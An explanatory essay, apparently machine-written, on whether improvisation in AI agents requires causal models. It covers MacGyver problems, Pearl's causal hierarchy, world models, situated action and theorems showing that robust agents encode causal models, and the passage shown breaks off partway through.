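# Causal reasoning and improvisation in AI agents: whether improvising requires causal models, and whether current systems have them

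## What improvisation and causal models are

Improvisation means reaching a goal without a prepared plan, by choosing actions on the spot. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a crow, a warehouse robot, or a language model running inside software that lets it browse, write code and call other programs. A causal model describes which variables affect which, and how, so it can be used to predict what happens when somebody steps in and changes one of them. Many researchers hold that improvisation depends on such a model. An agent with no plan has to choose among actions it has not tried before, and to choose well it seems to need some idea of what each would do.

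That leaves the questions of whether improvising requires a causal model and whether current AI systems have one they can use. Both answers depend a good deal on what "improvisation" and "causal model" mean.

### Improvising, and what resembles it

*The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) opens with the problem of cleaning a lint-covered suit without a lint remover. A person can use a roll of duct tape instead by peeling off one full turn, wrapping it back on with the sticky side out, and rolling it over the cloth.

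Someone who had read this tip in a magazine would be recalling a solution rather than improvising one, though the suit would come out just as clean. So whether an act is improvised depends on the agent's history, which makes improvisation hard to test in a language model whose training text may include the tip.

Following a plan is also different from improvising. When the Apollo 13 spacecraft was filling with carbon dioxide in 1970, engineers on the ground improvised a way to fit incompatible canisters to the air system with a plastic bag, a flight-manual cover and duct tape. The crew did little improvising, because they built the adapter from the engineers' instructions.

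Improvisation also differs from blind trial and error, though the boundary is not sharp. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Gizzi, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that must get out of a nine-square room and leave the lights off. The lights stay off only while something holds down a switch, and the robot knows only how to move about and push a box onto an empty square. It can solve the problem by leaving the box on the switch. Pushing the box around at random might get it there, but in a larger space that would take far too many tries. People who improvise do try things and see what happens, but they choose what to try based on what they expect to work.

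### The MacGyver problem

Sarathy and Scheutz express the idea in terms of classical planning, where a domain consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the state each action leads to. They define two domains for every agent. Its world, W, contains all the states and actions that its sensors and motors make possible, including ones it is unaware of. Its subdomain, Σ, is the part of W that the agent currently represents. A MacGyver problem is named after a 1980s television hero who got out of trouble with paper clips and rubber bands. It consists of a world W, a starting state s₀ and a goal g, where some sequence of actions in W leads from s₀ to g but no sequence in Σ does.

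Their toy case has a robot arm, three locations, a towel at L1 and a block at L2. The arm has five actions (reach, grasp, lift, carry, release), each with preconditions and effects. Moving the block to L3 takes all five in a row. If the arm is forbidden to touch the block, no plan exists, because every plan requires grasping it. The robot is missing a relation, "covered", and an action, "push". It may learn that moving the towel to L2 leaves the block covered, and that it can push things along a surface as well as lift them. Once its subdomain includes both the relation and the action, an ordinary planner can find the solution: lay the towel over the block and push both to L3.

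Sarathy and Scheutz call such an addition a domain extension. They let the agent make one by observation, by introspection or by taking advice. Taking advice fits poorly with improvisation, because an agent that is told about the towel has not worked anything out.

*MacGyver Problems* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2018) replaces the towel with a cup and sketches how a robot might make the discovery. The robot splits its pick-and-place routine into parts and drops the requirement that it hold an object up to move it, which leaves it with a nudge. Later it places the cup upside down over the block, detects that the block is no longer visible, and adds a new relation, "enclosed", to explain this. Further trials show that nudging the cup also moves the enclosed block. Sarathy and Scheutz worked out this illustration by hand and said that nobody yet had a method that generalised. They also showed that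 deciding whether a task is a MacGyver problem is EXPSPACE-complete. A computer can decide this in finite cases, but the computation required is impractical, so an agent needs rules of thumb even to recognise that it is stuck.

The definition is relative to the agent, so the same task can be a MacGyver problem for one robot and routine for another. In an earlier proposal, *Creative Solutions to Problems*, McCarthy (1999) counted a solution as creative if it uses concepts found neither in the problem's wording nor in the background knowledge. He deliberately left the solver out of the definition. The relative version is more useful for judging AI systems, but it requires the tester to find out what the system already had.

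Gizzi and colleagues object that the MacGyver definition covers planners but leaves out agents that learn. Their own definition describes an agent that manipulates its concepts, meaning states and actions, until it can reach a goal it couldn't reach before. Ordinary improvisation is broader than either definition. A cook who runs out of butter and uses oil instead may combine familiar actions in an unfamiliar order without needing a new concept. MacGyver problems are among the harder cases of improvisation.

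A planner's list of preconditions and effects is already a small causal model, because it gives the result of each action whether or not anyone has ever taken it. When an agent built as a planner extends its subdomain, it therefore extends a causal model. But Sarathy and Scheutz require no particular internal mechanism and judge an agent by its observed problem solving, so their framework leaves open whether an agent built differently could get the block across.

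### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, with no loops. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents. A full model adds a rule for how each variable depends on its parents. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sets out one version, the structural causal model, in which the rules are functions and a probability distribution covers the background factors that the model does not explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model entails the probabilities of observations, the effects of interventions, and the truth or probability of counterfactual claims.

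Take a company whose servers break down. Half of the faults are minor and half are major. Operators restart the server in 80% of minor faults and 20% of major ones. Servers recover from 90% of minor faults and 10% of major ones, restart or not. The graph has two arrows, from severity to restart and from severity to recovery, and none from restart to recovery. Severity is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together without one affecting the other. Over 1,000 faults the records would look like this:

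| | Minor faults | Major faults | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 400 | 100 | 360 + 10 = 370 | 0.74 |
| Not restarted | 100 | 400 | 90 + 40 = 130 | 0.26 |

So P(recovery | restart) = 0.74 and P(recovery | no restart) = 0.26. These are the recovery rates observed in cases with and without a restart. The expression do(restart) instead represents an intervention, in which someone sets the variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the graph, this removes the arrow from severity to restart and leaves the rest unchanged.

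Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, state the general rule, known as the truncated factorisation. Normally the probability of a whole case is the product of each variable's probability given its parents, which here is P(severity) × P(restart | severity) × P(recovery | severity). Under an intervention on restart, the middle factor drops out. Adding up over the two severities gives

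P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

and the sum for do(no restart) is the same. An agent that copies the correlation will restart every broken server and gain nothing by it.

Acting on a misleading correlation can cause harm. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients tend to have high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, so the drug appears to work. But if every patient took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if none did. The treated group did well because it consisted mostly of resistant patients.

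### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did the most to develop this approach, sorts causal questions into three levels. His note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* pairs each level with an activity.

Seeing covers associations, written P(y | x). For example, sales data are enough to establish that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Doing covers interventions, written P(y | do(x)), such as doubling the price of toothpaste. Past sales data are not enough to determine the effect, because customers may react to the new price in ways the old data don't show. Imagining covers counterfactuals, which concern a particular past case, such as whether a patient whose headache went away after taking an aspirin would have recovered without it. Answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

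The gap between doing and imagining is harder to see, but the server example shows it. Suppose an operator restarts a server with a major fault, and it recovers. Would it have recovered without the restart? Servers with major faults recover 10% of the time whether or not anyone restarts them, which is consistent with two situations. If restarts make no difference to any server, the answer is yes. If one in ten recovers only when somebody restarts it, and a different one in ten recovers only when nobody does, the answer is no. No trial, however large, can distinguish these situations. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level virtually always leave questions on the higher levels undetermined.

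Improvising mostly calls for the middle level, since the agent has to predict what will happen if it pushes the towel. It needs counterfactuals when an attempt fails and it has to work out which step caused the failure.

This formalism fits the MacGyver problem poorly, because a causal graph starts from a fixed list of variables and the robot with the towel can't make progress until it adds one. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, make a related criticism of structural causal models. People transfer causal knowledge from cups to bowls because the two have similar properties, and such analogies are awkward to express in a graph. Most people can also say at once what would happen if a balloon fell on a porcupine, even though they have never seen it happen. They know that needles pop balloons and that quills are like needles, and they build a small causal model for the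 occasion. This process, which Lange and Kording call causal induction, is closer to what an improviser needs than a finished graph is. The paper also defines a causal model broadly, as any model that treats an agent's actions as distinct from its observations, and by that definition graphs are one notation among several.

### World models

AI researchers more often speak of world models. A world model predicts the next state of an environment from the present state and an action. The term's technical meaning varies considerably between research communities, according to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition: an approximation, within a bounded error, of the environment's transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given state s and action a.

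Whether a model that predicts outcomes from actions has causal knowledge depends on how the actions in its data were chosen. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) states that the prediction given an action equals the prediction under do(action) if nothing unmeasured influences both the action and the outcome, as when someone randomises the actions. Otherwise the model is merely predictive.

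Suppose an engineer trains a world model on the operators' logs, and the logs omit severity. The model will estimate the probability of recovery after a restart as 0.74. That is accurate for predicting what happens when operators restart a server, but wrong for an agent that plans to restart all of them. Adding severity to the logs fixes the error, because among minor faults the probability of recovery is 0.9 with or without a restart. Letting the agent decide restarts by coin toss also fixes it, because the toss is unrelated to severity, and recovery is then about 0.50 with or without a restart. Lange and Kording make the same point with a light switch. If a switch and a lamp change together, someone else might be controlling both, but you can mostly rule that out once you flip the switch yourself and the lamp comes on.

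*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) compares world models for LLM agents that predict from observed sequences of events with ones that use dependencies inferred from interventions and their effects.

An accurate transition function can leave some causal facts undetermined. Richens and colleagues show that when one variable affects another in the same state, the transition function is almost always compatible with either causal direction. For example, if a server's temperature and error count rise in the same time step, a model may predict both correctly without determining whether heat produces the errors or error handling produces the heat. An agent planning among its usual actions doesn't need to know which, but the direction matters if someone installs a bigger fan, because cooling the server would reduce the errors only if heat produces them.

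Causal inference needs more assumptions than associational analysis does, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference*, and a log that doesn't record severity gives no sign that 0.74 is the wrong number to act on. *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, gives the distinction between prediction and causation less importance. It argues that a causal model is a predictive model whose predictions are conditional on someone applying a treatment, and that confounding is a problem for any prediction beyond the original sample anyway. Calling causal models predictive seems right as a matter of terminology, since 0.50 is also a prediction, but they still need the extra assumptions.

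### Three senses of having causal knowledge

People who say that an AI system "has" a causal model may mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that it answers causal questions correctly. For example, a language model given the figures above might be asked whether operators' restarts bring servers back, and reply that severity explains the pattern and restarts do nothing. Such tests take little effort to run and mark, but their results are easy to doubt because a correct answer may come from similar text in the training data. Richens and Everitt note that large models reach top accuracy on causal benchmarks, but that researchers still dispute whether the models use causal reasoning to get their answers.

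Or they may mean that an observer could recover a causal model from the system's behaviour. Imagine an agent that can restart a server for a fee or leave it alone. If it never pays, however small the fee and whatever the mix of faults, it acts as though restarts make no difference. By varying the choices and the circumstances, an observer could reconstruct much of the causal graph, including its numbers. Richens and Everitt call a sufficiently adaptable agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This claim concerns what the behaviour reveals, not how the agent produces it, so a big enough lookup table that listed the right action for every circumstance would qualify. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their own theorem shows the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one for planning or anything else.

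The most demanding claim is that the system has usable causal structure, meaning that it draws on a causal representation when it chooses what to do. To test this in a neural network, researchers have to find the internal activity that seems to represent the severity of the fault, alter it, and check whether the agent's choice changes as it would if the severity itself had changed.

An agent can have some of these without the others, in most combinations. A language model may correctly explain that restarts are useless, yet restart the servers anyway when put in charge of them. Lange and Kording point to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward which actions to take and can behave adaptively with no explicit internal model. Conversely, Richens and colleagues observe that an agent may have learned a good model of its world but plan so badly with it that their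 purely behavioural method might fail to recover the model, while a probe of the network's internals might succeed.

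## Arguments for and against the need for causal models

An agent that follows a routine can go by what happened when it, or somebody else, did the same thing before. An improviser has no such record for the act it is considering, at least in its present circumstances. The argument that it needs a causal model starts from there:

1. An improvised act has no record of outcomes in the situation at hand.
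2. An agent that chooses the act for its likely outcome must therefore predict that outcome from something else it knows.
3. That knowledge helps only if it stays true when the situation and the act change.
4. Causal mechanisms stay true in this way, and mere correlations need not.
5. So the agent needs knowledge of causal mechanisms.

Someone who has never heard the tip about removing lint with duct tape may still know that the sticky side lifts loose fibres off whatever it touches. This is still true when the tape is turned inside out and pressed against a suit. Knowing that duct tape is often found near leaking pipes would not help them remove the lint.

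The contrast between mechanisms and correlations is less sharp than the argument implies. Mechanisms hold only within limits; tape, for example, will not stick to wet wool. Some correlations are also good guides to new acts. A falling barometer does not cause storms, but a hiker who has never sheltered under an upturned canoe can use one to decide when to try it, because sheltering does not change the link between air pressure and weather. The same correlation would mislead a hiker who forced the needle back up to prevent the storm. An improviser therefore needs causal knowledge about what its own act will change, and can rely on correlations for the rest.

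### Pearl, Felin and Holweg, and Gopnik

Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can’t Reason Why*, imagine a drugstore that hands its pricing to a program called Charlie. Charlie finds that sales of toothpaste did not change when its price changed in the past, so it recommends raising the price. A month later, sales of toothpaste, floss and cookies have all dropped. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so customers had never had a cheaper store to go to. Charlie treated those past changes as evidence of what its own increase would do, but the store had never raised the price alone.

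Pearl and Mackenzie argued that causal models would let a machine predict the results of actions that nobody had tried, and they expected AI systems "that can plan actions without having seen such actions before". They also held that more data could not substitute for causal models. The Charlie example supports this second claim only for records like the old manager's, because records of randomly chosen prices would have shown customers leaving.

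The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) make a similar claim about human thought in *Theory Is All You Need*. They argue that people form a theory of how something works, use it to decide which experiments are worth running, and so produce new data. They contrast this with AI, which they say predicts from past data and cannot go beyond it. This contrast combines a claim about what new problems require with a claim about what particular machines can do, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

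The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2024), in *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, links causal knowledge to empowerment, a measure of control from reinforcement learning research. An agent's empowerment is the greatest amount of information that its choice of action can carry about what happens next. A working light switch gives one bit of empowerment over a lamp, because flipping it decides between two outcomes, and a disconnected switch gives none. In the server example, restarts and recovery share about 0.17 bits of information in the operators' logs, but this falls to zero once an agent picks restarts by coin toss. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore tend to drop misleading correlations and keep causal links.

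In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik (2025), report that both children and adults are sensitive to controllability and variability when they choose causal interventions. This is evidence about how people learn, but it does not show that every improviser must learn the same way. Control over familiar outcomes is also not enough for improvising. A fast typist can easily control what appears on a screen but may not know what to do when a key sticks.

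### Consulting the world instead of modelling it

An agent can choose an act by predicting its outcome, but it can also look around, do something small, and look again. In the 1980s several researchers, the best known of whom was Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at MIT, came to think that AI had badly overrated internal plans and models. A robot can sense the state of a room whenever it needs to, so a stored copy of the room may be redundant or out of date. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, took Brooks to hold that the vast majority of intelligent behaviour needs no concepts. Brooks did not quite reject everything internal, however. The historical study *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his later complaint that critics often took his earlier paper to advocate no representation at all.

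*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes Pengi, a program that improvises in roughly this way. Pengi plays Pengo, a video game in which a penguin kills hostile bees by kicking ice cubes at them. If no cube is in line with a bee, a planner might work out four steps: walk to the left of a cube, kick it to the right so that it stops against another cube, walk round to the top, and kick it down at the bee.

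Pengi stores no such sequence and runs no simulation. Its visual system repeatedly checks for particular arrangements. If a cube beside the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing stands between them, Pengi kicks it. If the cube is a little way off, Pengi walks towards it. If no cube is in line but two cubes form the arrangement above, Pengi walks to the one it can kick into place. Pengi may end up making the planner's four moves, but it makes the last one only because it can see that the cube and the bee are now in line. If the bee moves away halfway through, Pengi has no plan to repair.

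Agre and Chapman showed that an agent can improvise without a plan, but their program Pengi may still depend on causal knowledge. Its kicks work because of how cubes slide, and Agre and Chapman built that fact into its wiring. They say the arrangements Pengi looks for predict the course of events, and they correct a critic who thought they had ruled out any anticipation of the future. They also say that Pengi regularly does silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for, which are the situations where a MacGyver problem would arise.

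An agent can also act without a detailed plan and still need a causal model. The anthropologist Suchman (1985) compares two navigators to introduce *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars, the clouds and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman holds that all action is essentially like the second navigator's, however much planning goes into it. She may well be right about plans, but a sailor who turns the boat in response to a shift in the wind must have some grasp of what turning will do.

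An agent can mostly rely on looking instead of predicting when its acts are small, quick and easy to undo, but much less when they are not. Agre and Chapman gave three people brief directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. The directions didn't mention a fence that walkers had to go round or that one of the streets had no sign at the crossing, but all three people found their way. They could see the fence, whereas nobody can see whether a plank will bear their weight until they step on it. This is compatible with Kirsh's conclusion that creatures can control a startling amount of intelligent activity without reasoning, but that there is a limit to how far they can go without concepts. Agre and Chapman also grant that many activities need plans, possibly including a harder version of Pengo.

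Part of the dispute is over what counts as improvisation. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, complained that theories built around plans had treated improvisation as marginal, and Agre and Chapman, quoted in Spector's *Situated Activity*, called life "a continual improvisation". If walking round a fence counts, then a lot of improvisation needs very little causal modelling. The argument for causal models is stronger for acts whose results the agent can't simply see in advance.

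### Going by resemblance

An agent might also improvise without reasoning about causes, by finding the past case most like the present one. A cook who has no butter may use oil because both are fats used for frying, without knowing what fat does to a dough. With enough varied experience, an agent could find a close match for almost any situation.

Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so the agent has to know which resemblances matter. Felin and Holweg's main example, the invention of the aeroplane, shows how relying on the wrong one can mislead. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that human flight was impossible because no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly. Ostriches and emus stayed on the ground, and even turkeys and bustards rose with difficulty. Judged by weight, a flying machine carrying a person resembles the flightless birds. The Wright brothers instead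 studied how birds position their wings when they bank and turn. They split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test different wing shapes. Their measurements showed that figures from the German aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal overestimated lift.

Felin and Holweg admit that they picked this case opportunistically, and it doesn't cleanly compare causal reasoning with correlational reasoning. The astronomer Simon Newcomb also declared flight impossible, and his mistaken argument was causal, since he claimed that no combination of physical materials would permit it. The Wrights took about four years, so they weren't acting on the spot. Still, the example shows how a causal hypothesis can direct attention to the right variable when the obvious pattern in the data involves the wrong one.

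A defender of resemblance can reply that a learner can find out from experience which similarities matter. If objects of the same weight keep behaving differently and objects with the same wing shape keep behaving alike, a good learner will start to sort by wing shape. This seems right, particularly for a learner that chooses some of its own trials. But such a learner is now grouping things by the properties that make acts succeed or fail, and it is hard to say how it falls short of a causal learner. For example, someone who predicts that a porcupine will burst a balloon relies on a likeness between quills and needles, but that likeness is their sharpness, which is what bursts balloons. Richens and Everitt's theorem makes this convergence between the two kinds of learner precise for agents that adapt well to many changes in their environment.

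### Musical improvisation

Music is the most familiar kind of improvisation, and the argument for causal models fits it badly. A jazz soloist may play several notes a second, too fast to work out the consequences of each. Much of a solo is made up of phrases and patterns that the player has practised for years over similar chords. When the pianist does something unexpected, the soloist hears it and responds. A wrong note does little harm, and the next one can make it sound deliberate.

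A jazz soloist knows what each key or fret will do, which is a kind of causal knowledge, but thousands of hours of practice have given the player a record of those outcomes. Mostly the order and timing are new, so the premise that an improvised act has no record is only weakly true here. Denying that jazz is improvisation would be an odd way to save the argument. It is better to accept that some improvisers can do a lot with practised parts and quick feedback.

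Causal knowledge is more useful when something happens to the instrument. If a guitarist's B string snaps mid-solo, every practised fingering that uses it stops working. A player who knows that each fret raises the pitch by a semitone can work out that the missing open B is also at the fourth fret of the G string, while one who has learned only the fingerings has to search for it. The search lasts a few notes and harms nobody, so even here causal knowledge is a convenience rather than a necessity.

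### Necessary or only helpful

No single act of improvisation requires a causal model, since an agent can always hit on the right act by luck. To be defensible, the claim that improvising requires causal models has to be about succeeding reliably, across many situations and in few attempts.

Whether an agent needs knowledge to improvise, or just finds it very useful, depends on how many attempts it has time to make. Suppose an agent has ten objects and can use each in ten ways. That makes 100 possible acts and a million possible sequences of three. If exactly one sequence works and each attempt takes a minute, trying them in random order without repeats takes nearly a year on average. An agent that knows enough to rule out nine acts in ten at every step has only 1,000 sequences to try, which takes about eight hours on average.

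The argument is therefore strongest when an agent gets only one attempt, errors do serious harm, and the objects are new to it. The agent then cannot use trial and error, cannot safely learn from the results of its actions, and has few past cases to go by. A surgeon whose clamp breaks during an operation, with only an unfamiliar instrument within reach, faces all three conditions. The cook with the oil and someone playing a video game that restarts after every death face almost none of this.

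At most, the argument supports the claim that an improviser needs information about what its actions do, however that information is stored. A causal graph would be enough, but a sailor's feel for a boat might be too, as might Pengi's wiring over a narrow range. The claim that an improviser must hold an explicit causal model and compute with it requires a further argument.

### Whether any algorithm can improvise

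Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, agree that an improviser has to find suitable causal properties in the objects around it. But they argue that no algorithm can do this, where an algorithm is any process that a universal Turing machine could run. That covers all software on present computers, including software that controls robots.

Roli and colleagues base their argument on affordances, the uses or obstacles that an object or situation offers a particular agent. A screwdriver drives screws, but it can also open a paint tin, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They hold that its possible uses are indefinite in number and can't be listed in advance, because they depend on goals and circumstances that keep changing. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts, but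 the first use doesn't imply the second. An algorithm, they say, works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects, properties and relations, which they call its ontology. It can recombine these but can't add to them. They conclude that it will never discover a use that wasn't already at least implicit in its ontology, whereas organisms do so all the time.

They concede that a planning program could find the coconut trick if it had a list of properties that included the block's hard, sharp corners, the fact that coconuts are breakable, and a rule that breakable things break when they hit hard, sharp corners. This concession is important because the program wouldn't need a list of uses. Given 50 hard-cornered objects and 200 breakable ones, it could derive 10,000 uses from that single rule, none of which anybody wrote down. A chess program works without a list of all the positions it might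 meet, and a short grammar can generate sentences that nobody has ever uttered. No one can list the uses of an engine block, but it doesn't follow that no program can generate them as needed.

Roli and colleagues would answer that such a use was implicit in the program's premises, so it isn't a discovery. They say much the same about deep learning. A network can find correlations that nobody specified, but its designers chose the training set-up and the measure of success, so in their view its ontology was still implicitly predefined. But if whatever follows from a system's starting point counts as predefined, no algorithm could discover anything, whatever it did, and we can no longer use the claim to predict what a machine would do with a coconut. The same standard would count against human discovery too, since people start with senses and brains they did not design.

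A better version of their objection is that the list of properties might omit the one that matters. They compare an algorithm to Lego bricks, which can combine only in the ways their studs allow unless somebody cuts or tapes them. A missing property is a real problem for a planner with a few dozen hand-written predicates, and it is why Sarathy and Scheutz's robot could not move its block until it added "covered" and "push". It is less of a problem for a program that represents shapes, masses and forces. Such a program can calculate what happens when a coconut hits an engine block without having any concept of a corner, and could do the same for a brick cut in half.

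Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, restates the objection by arguing that organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and ambiguous and most problems are ill-defined. Algorithms, in his account, live in a small world of instructions, computing environment and data, where everything is already defined. But a system whose data has a fixed format can still meet situations its designers did not list. A camera's designers decide how many pixels it has, but not what will appear in front of it. Human eyes also have a fixed format, although humans live in what Jaeger calls a large world.

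Both papers also argue that algorithms have no goals of their own, because nothing matters to them the way staying alive matters to an organism. That may be true, but improvisers often work towards goals that other people set, as the Apollo 13 engineers did. Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that it may not be possible to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency by observation. They answer that their account of agency explains more about living things. That may be a good reason to care about the difference in biology, but an imitation that opens the coconut still achieves the goal.

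Roli and colleagues' most useful example is a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, or just as easily that it slides to the left. Roli and colleagues argue that the robot couldn't know which of these facts to pursue and would depend on luck, because no measure of progress would guide it from one step to the next. This is about right for a robot that knows nothing about how things break. But if the robot knows that shells crack when enough force lands on a small area, it can work backwards from the goal and has a reason to look for something heavy with an edge.

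## Proofs that a capable agent must have learned a model of its world

Attempts to prove that competence requires a model go back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published their good regulator theorem. The theorem shows only that at least one optimal controller responds to each state of a system in a fixed way. That response could be the same for every state. For example, a heater that is always on responds the same way to every temperature without having a model of the room. Richens and Everitt object that many people read too much into the theorem when they take it to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system.

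Since 2024 several researchers have proved stronger results. They assume an agent that does well across a wide range of circumstances or goals, and they describe a procedure for working out from its choices how its world behaves. If the procedure succeeds, the agent's choices must contain that information, whatever the agent is made of and however it was trained.

### Coping with changed circumstances

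The agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem makes a single decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Somebody then changes the environment, tells the agent what changed, and has it decide again without practice. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best possible policy.

Richens and Everitt call these changes local interventions. Each one alters a variable without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing it at some value or shifting an object two metres to the left. Several interventions can be applied at once or chosen among at random, for example by stopping a fan with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaving it alone.

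Suppose the agent has no regret under any such change. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost every environment that meets a few conditions, its choices then determine the causal graph over all the variables that directly or indirectly affect its utility, along with every probability in the graph. If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model, with errors that shrink in proportion to δ when δ is small. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

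Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cured certain diseases and caused side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients. If she makes good decisions there, and would after any other change of this kind, she must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the intuition by working backwards through the causal graph. An agent that keeps its utility high despite disturbances must know how the direct causes of utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

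### Reading a causal model off an agent's bets

The proof is easiest to follow in a case with two variables. A server's fan is either running or stopped, and its temperature is either normal or hot. The server is hot 70% of the time when the fan is stopped and 10% of the time when it is running. An agent that has learned to act well given these facts bets on whether the server is hot, without seeing the fan or the temperature. It scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An engineer who doesn't know the facts tries to work them out from the agent's bets.

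She starts by announcing that she will stop the fan. The agent bets on hot, which tells her only that a stopped fan makes heat more likely than not. To get a number, she announces a gamble instead: with probability q she will stop the fan, and otherwise she will cool the server to a normal temperature directly. The chance that the server is hot is now 0.7q, so hot is the better bet only if 0.7q is more than 0.5. As she raises q from 0 to 1, the agent switches from normal to hot at q = 5/7, or about 0.71. The two bets are equally good at that point, which gives her the probability she wants:

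P(hot | do(fan stopped)) × 5/7 = 1/2, so P(hot | do(fan stopped)) = 0.7

She then repeats the exercise but forces the fan to run. The agent now bets on normal, so she mixes this intervention with heating the server directly. The agent switches at q = 5/9, so P(normal | do(fan running)) is 0.9 and the chance of heat is 0.1. Since the temperature changes with how she sets the fan, the fan must affect the temperature. A causal graph has no loops, so the temperature can't also affect the fan.

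The engineer still needs to know how often the fan stops by itself. She leaves the fan alone with probability q and otherwise heats the server. The agent switches at q = 2/3, so the server is ordinarily hot a quarter of the time. If the fan stops with probability f, then 0.7f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.25, so f is also 0.25. She now has the complete causal model without having looked at the fan or a thermometer. In larger graphs, Richens and Everitt work backwards in the same way, from the direct causes of utility to more distant ones.

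If the agent has some regret, these estimates become less precise. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the engineer can tell only that the true value, 0.7, lies between 0.67 and 0.74. If its regret is at most 0.01, that range narrows to between 0.69 and 0.71. She may also miss weak causes. If stopping the fan raised the chance of heat by only one percentage point, the bets of the agent with the higher regret might not reveal any effect.

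### What the proof takes for granted

The engineer had to know how the agent's score depends on the temperature and which variables to ask about. Richens and Everitt assume that both are known, and that the list of variables includes every common cause of the others. The agent doesn't have to observe all of these variables, but it must cope with interventions on each of them.

The best decision also has to depend on the circumstances. If a bet on hot paid 1 whatever the temperature, the agent could always make that bet without knowing anything about fans. Richens and Everitt say "almost all" environments because some are balanced so exactly that a cause doesn't affect the agent's choices. For example, a variable may change how widely another one varies but not its average, when only the average matters to the agent. Such exact coincidences have probability zero if the numbers that describe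 an environment come from a smooth distribution.

Richens and Everitt argue that telling the agent about each change only makes its task easier, so the theorem is also relevant to agents that have to find out for themselves what has gone wrong, as improvisers often do. An agent that copes without being told could ignore the information if it were given, so it needs at least as much knowledge as one that relies on it.

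The requirement to cope with every local intervention is harder to satisfy, because no real agent keeps its regret low under every conceivable change to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. That is plausible, but they did not prove how large a part.

The 2024 theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect anything in the environment that in turn affects its utility. Prediction and classification generally meet this condition, as when an agent bets on the server's temperature without changing it, but most control problems don't. This is the most troublesome condition for improvisation. An improvised act normally helps by changing something, so the theorem by itself covers very little improvisation. Richens and Everitt expected that others could extend the theorem, because they had used the condition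 mainly to simplify the proofs.

### When the agent's acts change its world

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They use "mediation" to mean that an agent's action affects its utility through the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), describes an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It is rewarded if the grass is wet and penalized for using the sprinkler. Its decision affects whether the grass is wet, which in turn affects its reward.

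Ceriscioli and Mohan keep the basic method of mixing interventions until the best action changes. The figures 0.7, 0.1 and 5/7 in the server case come from their worked example, in which the agent's decision affects one of the two variables.

The workshop paper replaces the old condition with a requirement that the observer already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler case, she could work out how likely rain is in each month, but she would have to know beforehand how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. An improviser is usually unsure of the direct effect of an unfamiliar act. The agent presumably has to know this effect to choose well, but a proof that assumes the observer already knows it can't establish that the agent learned it.

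The gap is smaller for agents that act repeatedly. Ceriscioli and Mohan divide time into steps and assume the observer initially knows only the effects a decision has within the same step. The observer can then work out effects that appear in the next step. For example, if a robot pushes a towel and the towel has moved a step later, the observer can learn what pushing does from the robot's choices.

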